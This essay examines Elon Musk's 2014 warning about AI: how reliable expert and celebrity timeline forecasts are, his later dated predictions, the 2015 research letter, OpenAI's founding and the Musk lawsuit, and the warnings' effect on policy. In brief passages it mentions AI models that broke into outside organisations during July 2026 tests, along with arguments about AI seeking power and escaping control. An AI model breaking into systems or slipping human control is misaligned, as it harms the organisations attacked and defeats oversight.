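Rodney Brooks used this research to argue that experts only guess. He relied on a finding that experts' dates were indistinguishable from everyone else's, which first appeared in Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that this finding was a mistake. The data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a date, and counted everyone marked "expert authority" as an expert.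 That label meant roughly that the forecaster had appealed to expert judgement without giving further reasons. Brooks and Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by the forecaster's field:

| Group | Forecast 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecast more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
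| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who worked on AGI gave earlier dates than outsiders did, so Musk was unusual as an outsider who gave an early one. The samples are small, and they don't show which group was right. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they know more, or because people who already think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

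People also choose whether to announce a date. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares dates that people volunteered in public with survey answers from similar people, and the volunteered dates were roughly ten years earlier, probably because people with startling dates are keener to share them. A date in a headline is therefore likely to be earlier than the typical view, even if the person who gave it is sincere.

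### Testing the email

Armstrong and colleagues drew on research showing that experts judge well when they repeat a task often, get quick feedback and can break the problem into parts. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who forecasts human-level AI may wait decades. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise readers to look for stated assumptions, a claim that events could prove false, and a good record on earlier forecasts. They expected chief executives and physicists to be no more accurate about AI than anyone else, so only the reasons given for an outsider's forecast can make it credible.

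Musk's email does badly on all three. The only reason he gave for the five and ten years was the speed of progress, and he didn't say how capable AI would have to become to be dangerous. He also tacitly assumed that more of the same work would be enough. Armstrong and colleagues call such work "grind" and contrast it with "insight", a new idea whose timing is much harder to predict. AI turned out to need at least one insight, the transformer. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which AI has since helped to find.

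The email also doesn't predict an outcome that can be checked, since "something seriously dangerous" can be read in at least three ways. And Musk had no known record of dated forecasts about AI.

Readers find it hard to apply such tests to a famous person because of the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone who is brilliant at one thing is good at others. Musk had built rockets that reached orbit, so people found it easy to believe what he said about computers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that somebody else made the forecast, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. The LessWrong reader who thought a crank had written the email was unintentionally doing this.

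These tests are far from reliable. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people working for two months could make a significant advance on problems such as getting machines to use language. They included some of the best computer scientists alive and had divided the problem sensibly, but they were badly wrong. Ten years later Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, predicted that the field's optimism would fade. He was largely right, though he went too far in suggesting that digital computers were near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues admit that by any reasonable standard readers should have trusted the Dartmouth forecast. A forecast that fails the tests deserves little weight, but that is no reason to believe the opposite.

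### Musk's later dates

Readers today have a series of forecasts from Musk about when AI will surpass people, which readers in 2014 did not have. He gave one in July 2020, in an interview that The Irish Times reprinted. In May 2022 he named 2029 on Twitter, in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022). In April 2024 he predicted a shorter wait, in a conversation with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund that Fortune (2024) reported. LatestLY and PPC Land covered his appearance at Davos in January 2026. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) gives a longer extract from the April 2024 forecast and adds a new one from August 2026.

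| When | Musk's words | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years from now" | July 2025 | False |
| May 2022 | "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then" | End of 2029 | Open |
| April 2024 | "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" | End of 2025 | False |
| April 2024 | AI "will probably exceed all humans in 5 years" | April 2029 | Open |
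| January 2026 | AI that "might" be "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open, with under four weeks left for the earlier date |
| January 2026 | "smarter than all of humanity collectively" by "2030 or 2031" | End of 2031 | Open |
| August 2026 | "anything digital" at "a superhuman level by the end of next year" | End of 2027 | Open |

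"Smarter" is vague, but the two expired forecasts were wrong by any ordinary meaning of the word. At the end of 2025, the best models still failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person six hours. The forecast of August 2026 is much easier to check, because a single digital task that people still do better than AI would refute it.

If Musk had been tracking a fixed event, the wait he predicted should have shrunk as AI improved. Instead it grew at first, from under five years in 2020 to seven and a half in 2022. By April 2024, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had fallen to about 21 months for AI smarter than any one person. It has hardly changed since then. It was between 11 and 23 months in January 2026, and 16 months in August for the somewhat different claim about digital work. Over the same period, the length of the software tasks that AI could complete grew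 from minutes to many hours.

Musk's forecast of when AI will exceed the sum of human intelligence has moved even more steadily. He said five years in April 2024, about five years in January 2026, and about five years again in July 2026, when he spoke to The Economist. Over those twenty-seven months, his predicted date moved later by about the same amount. Shane Legg, by contrast, has kept roughly the same year since 2011, so the time left until his predicted date has shrunk from seventeen years to two.

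Musk seems to be consistently over-optimistic about speed. Both of his forecasts in the table that have expired were too early. The forecast in his 2014 email was also too early, though by less than two years on the capability reading. His forecasts in other fields have had the same problem. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus recalls that Musk said in 2015 that fully self-driving cars were two years away and repeated much the same thing every year. Fortune adds that he originally said SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024.

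The shortest forecasts come due first, so someone who made one bold and one moderate forecast every year would look reckless for a while. Musk's most moderate date, 2029, is still open and is now close to what Hassabis and Legg expect. In June 2022 it seemed so implausible that Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered him a bet against it. Marcus says that Musk also ignored two later offers of a million-dollar bet. Ignoring them is weak evidence about his confidence, because another dollar is worth almost nothing to him, as someone in the LessWrong discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* had noted years before.

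A better sign is how a forecaster treats mistakes. When nine volunteers checked Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009, they judged 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong and colleagues considered impressive for such specific claims. But reviews that Kurzweil commissioned rated 102 out of 108 as right. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that he made poor use of feedback, and that his trend lines deserved more trust than his judgement. Marcus makes a similar complaint about Musk, saying that he "quietly" moved the date from 2025 to 2027 without discussing why the first one had failed.

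### Did Musk know something others didn't?

Musk justified his 2014 date by citing private information, his "direct exposure" to DeepMind as an investor. He has used the same argument since. In 2020 he said working with AI at Tesla let him speak with confidence, and in January 2026 he told an interviewer, "I don't just have court side seats—I'm on the court" (Fortune (2026)).

The people doing the work saw everything an investor saw and more, and most of them gave longer dates. DeepMind's founders wrote of "a generation" of research. Legg's date was earlier, but he had put it on his blog in 2011, so nobody needed to invest in the company to learn it. Musk's private information could justify his date only if the founders had shown him something alarming and then misled the public about it, or had failed to understand their own results. Neither is impossible, but a simpler explanation is that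 founders show investors their most impressive work, and an investor who sees little else concludes that everything is moving that fast.

The Tesla forecast of 2020 is a direct test of the argument, and it failed.

Hassabis was openly annoyed by celebrity warnings. International Business Times' *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* quotes him in 2017 as saying it was not helpful for people who were incredible in their own domains to comment on "something they actually know very little about". He was right that Musk and Gates knew less about AI than he did. But his own estimate that technology worth worrying about was "many, many decades" away was much further off than Musk's estimate of ten years, so knowing more about AI had not made him better at predicting when the danger would come.

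Musk's email should still have carried some weight. A reader might have started with the most-cited researchers' figure, a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2024. If that reader thought Musk was twice as likely to write such an email if human-level AI was coming by then than if it wasn't, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 2:9, a chance of about 18%. If the reader thought he was four times as likely to write it, the chance would be 31%. Either figure would have been good reason to pay attention, but even the higher one left human-level AI by 2024 less likely than not.

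A group of researchers is usually a better guide than any one person, however well placed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) notes that the average of many forecasts tends to be more accurate than a forecaster picked at random, and that progress in fields such as solar energy has been surprisingly regular even though nobody can predict individual breakthroughs.

But researchers can also underestimate how fast AI will progress. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved the year after the survey.

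### Who gained from an early date?

Each side accused the other of having a motive. Critics of the warnings usually say that alarming forecasts bring publicity and make AI sound powerful enough to invest in. Marcus says Musk's errors "invariably" push up the price of his shares, and Fortune observes that Musk's forecasts are often premature when they involve something he is trying to sell.

That charge is much stronger for the recent forecasts than for the email. In 2014 Musk had no AI model on the market, and he had not meant the email for publication. According to Fortune (2023), he used his only one-on-one meeting with President Obama to argue for regulating AI, although his companies had plenty of other business with the government. By 2026 he was selling Grok, his company xAI's model. In October 2025 he put the chance that Grok 5 would be the first AGI at 10%, according to Sherwood News.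 Less than a year later, the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that when asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI. He has also said that Tesla will be one of the first companies to reach AGI.

Musk now sees far more of how a frontier model develops than he did as a minority investor in DeepMind, but he also earns far more if people believe him, which gives him more reason to exaggerate. Readers who give his recent dates extra weight because of his access should also discount them for his financial interest.

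Researchers also had interests, some favoring early dates and others late ones. An early date attracts funding, while a late one keeps regulators away and protects the field from another "AI winter". A researcher who has spent a career on a problem may also dislike hearing that it will soon be solved, or that solving it would be a disaster. These motives are a reason to examine a claim more closely, but they can't show that a date is wrong, because an honest forecaster with a company to fund might give the same one.

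Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) studied 31 texts on AI by prominent technology commentators, most of them from the year after ChatGPT's release. The commentators included both enthusiasts and people who feared catastrophe. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, they argue that confident claims about the future leave less room for democratic decisions, and they focus more on this effect than on the speakers' motives. A date can have this effect. Voters may see no point in debating whether anyone should build superintelligence if they believe it is two years away whatever they do, or if they believe it is a century away. But a date that discourages debate may still be correct.

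### Judging the danger without the date

Whether AI could be dangerous is a separate question from when it will be. In the LessWrong discussion of Musk's email, one participant who was developing AI himself expected better-than-human performance by 2018 but dismissed the dangers as pseudo-scientific. Musk thought AI was near and dangerous, Bostrom thought it was dangerous but probably further off, and Andrew Ng saw no danger for a very long time.

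Musk's predicted dates are as near as ever, but he sounds much less frightened. In July 2025 he said AI would "most likely" be good for mankind, according to Hetzner (2025), in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. A year later he told The Economist that humans would lose control within ten years, and he also predicted an "age of amazing abundance".

The two questions also call for different evidence. A reader who wants to know whether the danger is real can check each step of the argument, regardless of whether Musk, Bostrom or an anonymous student wrote it. But if someone gives a date without explaining how they reached it, the reader has to rely on that person's judgement.

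Armstrong and colleagues concluded that predicted dates for AI contain little useful information. They gave more credit to Steve Omohundro's version of the argument about goals and power, in which the machine is built only to play chess well. They thought it nearly certain that AI *could* develop drives to improve itself and gain power. The claim that it very probably *would* needed further assumptions, since many intelligent people feel no such urges. They added that critics kept proposing easy ways to remove the danger, and that each proposal had turned out to have a flaw.

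A careful reader in November 2014 could have ignored Musk's date and still taken his warning seriously. Most of what people warning about AI wanted at the time, such as more safety research, did not depend on the date. The date matters much more for expensive decisions, such as whether a company should stop training its best model, but in 2014 nobody was asking any company to do that.

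## What did the warnings lead to?

Most of the people who warned about AI in 2014 wanted more research into making it safe, and some was under way within a year. OpenAI's founding, many newspaper stories and several government reports on AI also followed the warnings, but some of these might have happened anyway. Emails and announcements show what a few of the people involved were thinking. For the rest, the order of events is almost the only evidence.

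### A letter that sceptics could sign

The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015. According to Stop Killer Robots, Musk attended, along with dozens of others who signed an open letter released about a week later. *AI Magazine* later printed the letter and listed ten authors, all of whom worked in AI. Neither Musk nor Hawking was among them.

The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015), is short and mild. It gives no date for any danger and does not mention extinction. The ten authors wrote that AI might help end disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to gain such benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their main demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

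A twelve-page document attached to the letter sorted the research into four kinds:

- *Verification* asks whether engineers built the system correctly, for example whether a self-driving car always obeys the speed limit its designers set.
- *Validity* asks whether they built the right system. A car that obeys the limit perfectly may still block an ambulance.
- *Security* is about keeping attackers out.
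- *Control* asks whether people can still fix a system after discovering that they built it wrong.

Under the last heading, the document quoted Eric Horvitz of Microsoft on the possibility that people might one day lose control of superintelligences. It treated this alarming prospect as a question for researchers.

This let people who rejected the alarm sign the letter. The Future of Life Institute lists Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Peter Norvig among the signatories. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who feared superintelligence and people like Etzioni, who thought one-sided press coverage was damaging the field. Etzioni's signature therefore doesn't show that he agreed with Musk. But newspapers put Hawking and Musk first, so many readers probably took the letter for another celebrity warning. The letter began with over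 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and ended with 11,251.

The warnings of 2014 did not clearly cause the letter. Tegmark and others founded the institute in March 2014, before Hawking's first article, which Tegmark co-wrote. The letter and the warnings came partly from the same people. The letter also mentions a panel on the long-term future of AI that the field's main professional association set up in 2008, so researchers were already considering the subject before the 2014 warnings.

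### Ten million dollars

The letter led to a donation from Musk, who on 15 January 2015 pledged the institute $10 million for research. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) reproduced the announcement, in which he gave his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He added that he agreed with them. He had already been worried for at least two years, so the letter can't have caused his worry, but it gave him something to fund.

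Most of the money was to go to technical research, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015). By July, 37 research groups had shared the first $7 million, Fortune (2015) reported. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, had also added funds. The grants included $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control" and $1.5 million for a research centre run by Oxford and Cambridge, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the university's share would make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

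These sums were large only relative to the field, which was tiny. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) put the annual budgets of MIRI and Bostrom's institute at about $1 million each. Musk's gift would have funded both for about five years.

It is much harder to tell whether the research made AI safer. The most influential safety method of the next few years, training a program on people's judgements of its behaviour, came from OpenAI and DeepMind. Its lead author, Paul Christiano, had signed the January letter as a graduate student, but he developed the method at OpenAI. Musk was funding OpenAI too, on a larger scale than the research.

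### "Someone other than Google"

Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but unlikely to kill everybody. In part 2 he argued for regulation. Unlike Musk, he thought superhuman machines were "probably still decades" away.

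Three months later, on 25 May, Altman proposed building such a machine in an email to Musk. He had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wanted "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit so that the technology would belong to the world. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation of emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit and on OpenAI's blog.

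By 24 June Altman had a plan for seven to ten people to start work on "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the answer was not obvious. Altman proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Altman, Musk and Gates had all publicly warned about AI within the previous eight months.

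OpenAI opened in December 2015 with Altman and Musk as its chairmen and $1 billion in pledges. Musk had wanted to announce far more than the $100 million the others had in mind, but he gave only about $44 million, which was more than four times what he had pledged for safety research that January.

Musk has explained his motive for co-founding OpenAI several times. He told Tucker Carlson, in an interview that a participant quotes beneath the *OpenAI Email Archives*, that OpenAI existed because Larry Page of Google was not taking AI safety seriously enough. Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life, and Musk later said this was "the last straw". Musk may be misremembering his motives, but the emails support him on the main point, since Altman's first message was already about beating Google.

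Fear of AI therefore helped to create OpenAI, but it is less clear that the public warnings did. Musk feared Google before he gave his warnings, and Altman's fear probably came largely from Bostrom's book, which both men had read. Altman may have learned from Musk's statements whom to ask for money, but he doesn't mention them in the emails. Nobody in the correspondence cites a five- or ten-year timeline as a reason to hurry.

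### What the court decided

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of abandoning OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity and pursuing profit instead. OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a profit-making company himself, as long as he controlled it. He had registered one in September 2017 as a possible future structure. When he didn't get majority ownership, OpenAI said, "he walked away and told us we would fail".

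In an email from that dispute, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, reminded Musk that one of OpenAI's aims was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They wrote that he feared Demis Hassabis might create one, and that it would be a bad idea to set up a structure in which Musk himself could.

The case went to trial in April 2026. On 18 May a jury of nine took two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late, according to DW. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed his claims. She said so much evidence supported the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot", quoted in Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against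 OpenAI*.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because the claims were filed too late. The judge had also ruled that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The lawsuit helps in judging the warnings mainly because it made correspondence public.

### Did fear of AI start the race?

OpenAI's critics say that people who feared AI made it more dangerous by building it. One reader of the *OpenAI Email Archives* wrote that Musk had ended up "dramatically heating up the race for AGI", in which DeepMind had previously had no real competition. Another thought the founders should have accepted that AI was coming but not hastened it themselves.

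The charge is partly right. Facebook and Baidu already had large AI laboratories in 2015, so DeepMind was not alone, but neither was openly trying to build human-level AI, as OpenAI was. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 pushed Google, which had built similar chatbots and held them back, to release its own within months. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, and Musk founded xAI in 2023. Three of the leading American AI companies thus go back to the project Altman proposed in May 2015. Two of the three made the models that broke into outside organisations during tests in July 2026.

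The founders' main reply, in Altman's first email, is that if nobody can stop AI, staying out of the race only leaves it to somebody worse. This is a serious argument, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI made AI arrive sooner. Even if AI was inevitable, it might have arrived several years later without OpenAI, and several more years of safety research would have been very valuable. Anyone can also make the same argument. Altman used it about Google, and Musk could use it about Altman when he founded xAI. Each new company then gave the others another reason to hurry.

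During OpenAI's founding, Brockman wrote that he hoped it would be "a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any one company, but that did not happen.

Altman also replied, in an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*, that he expected "many, many AIs" to stop the occasional bad one, just as most people are good and can together contain a criminal. He thought a single AI a billion times more powerful than anything else would be far more dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that relying on many AIs would work only if AI improves slowly and people can easily control it. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which a program as clever as a cow on 1 January has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Nobody could control such a program, so it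 would hardly matter who owned it, and publishing the designs would let the least careful people build one.

Sutskever read Alexander's essay and wrote to the other founders in January 2016 that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as AI got closer. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI began to do so in 2019, when it delayed the release of GPT-2.

So far, Altman has been right about the first of Alexander's conditions. AI took about seven years to go from GPT-2 to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, rather than the one month in Alexander's example, and several companies have models of similar strength. Altman has been less accurate about the second condition, because companies do not find their models easy to control.

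OpenAI's defenders can also point to its safety work, including Christiano's method, a real achievement that the company paid for. But the method also made chatbots follow instructions well enough to sell, which brought in the money for larger models. It probably made each model safer while speeding up the race, and nobody has a good way to measure the net effect.

### Newspapers and governments

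The fullest study of the warnings' influence on policy is *Exploring expanding expertise*, by the sociologist Vassilis Galanos (2019). It gives a chronology of statements about AI as an existential threat between 2014 and 2018, and follows them through the press and into government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos calls the speakers "expanding experts", people with undeniable expertise in one field who extend their authority to another, where their knowledge is questionable. Hawking, an expert on black holes, was an expanding expert when he spoke about AI.

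Galanos found that the statements influenced the policy documents and that AI experts were largely absent from the debates, and recommends bringing them into policymaking. A chronology is a good way to find out who repeated whom, but it can't show what governments would have written if Musk and Hawking had kept quiet. A mention in a report also matters much less than a law. Experts did have some involvement, however, since AI researchers wrote the January letter.

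Two documents from the period suggest that governments noticed the warnings and did little about them. The Obama White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy". The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on robots mentioned the possibility of AI surpassing human intellect in the long term, but most of it was about matters such as who should pay when a robot causes damage.

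Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), had people rate thirty years of paragraphs about AI from the *New York Times*. Coverage rose sharply from 2009, five years before the warnings, and stayed more hopeful than fearful throughout. Fear of losing control of AI became more common in the last few years of the study. The warnings may have contributed, but deep learning was also making AI more impressive in those years, and the study can't separate the two effects.

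Opinion polls are even less useful for judging the warnings' effect. In a 2015 Monmouth University poll, 44% of Americans said they were worried that AI might threaten the existence of the human race. By early 2023 the figure was 55%. The first poll came after the warnings, so it gives no baseline. The second came just after the release of ChatGPT, which is a much likelier reason for the increase than warnings made about eight years earlier.

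### The Luddite Award

The warnings also drew criticism. In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that promotes new technology, gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse. The award is named after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Members of the public had voted online on ten nominees, including the campaign to ban killer robots. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, conceded that Musk and Hawking were pioneers of science and technology, but thought they had done the public a disservice by demonising AI.

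The award was an odd one for Musk, who had helped found an AI laboratory the month before. Alarm has not deprived the field of money and talent, if that was the fear. Investment in AI grew enormously over the next ten years, and some of it came from people who were worried about AI.

A better objection is that people ignore a warning if an earlier one got its date wrong. This happens with other dangers. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in American regions where more of the recent warnings had been false, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

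There is little sign that the missed date made people take later warnings about AI less seriously. Musk's five-year date passed in 2019, but the share of Americans worried about extinction was higher in 2023 than in 2015. A 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence has 134,015 signatures by the Future of Life Institute's count, about twelve times as many as the letter of January 2015. These comparisons are crude, because AI had become far more powerful in the meantime and the numbers might have been higher without the missed date. But the missed date may have had less effect than false tornado alarms, because sirens sound in the same town every year, while few people remembered Musk's email, which was online for a few days in 2014.

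People who kept track of failed predictions could blame the forecaster and still believe AI was dangerous. Gary Marcus has collected Musk's failed predictions and offered to bet against him, but both men signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

### Scoring a warning that people act on

Suppose an engineer warns a town that the river will flood its houses within ten years. The town builds a wall, and the houses stay dry. To judge the warning fairly, people have to find out how high the water rose against the wall, because the dry houses alone make the engineer look wrong.

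The models of 2024 could not yet have caused a catastrophe on their own, so the safety research of the previous ten years had not prevented one. The capability reading probably failed for the same reason, and so does a similar argument that Musk's defenders could make, that nothing terrible happened by November 2024 because people listened. Their argument will be stronger in future, because companies now have safeguards on models that might be able to help with a biological attack. If no such attack happens, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was smaller than the companies thought.

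Musk deserves less credit for the timing of his warning because he co-founded OpenAI, which helped to bring the danger closer. The July 2026 break-ins came twenty months after his ten-year limit, a fairly near miss, but models from OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic carried them out. If OpenAI's founding brought such models forward by two years, which is only a guess, the break-ins would otherwise have come in July 2028, 44 months after his limit.
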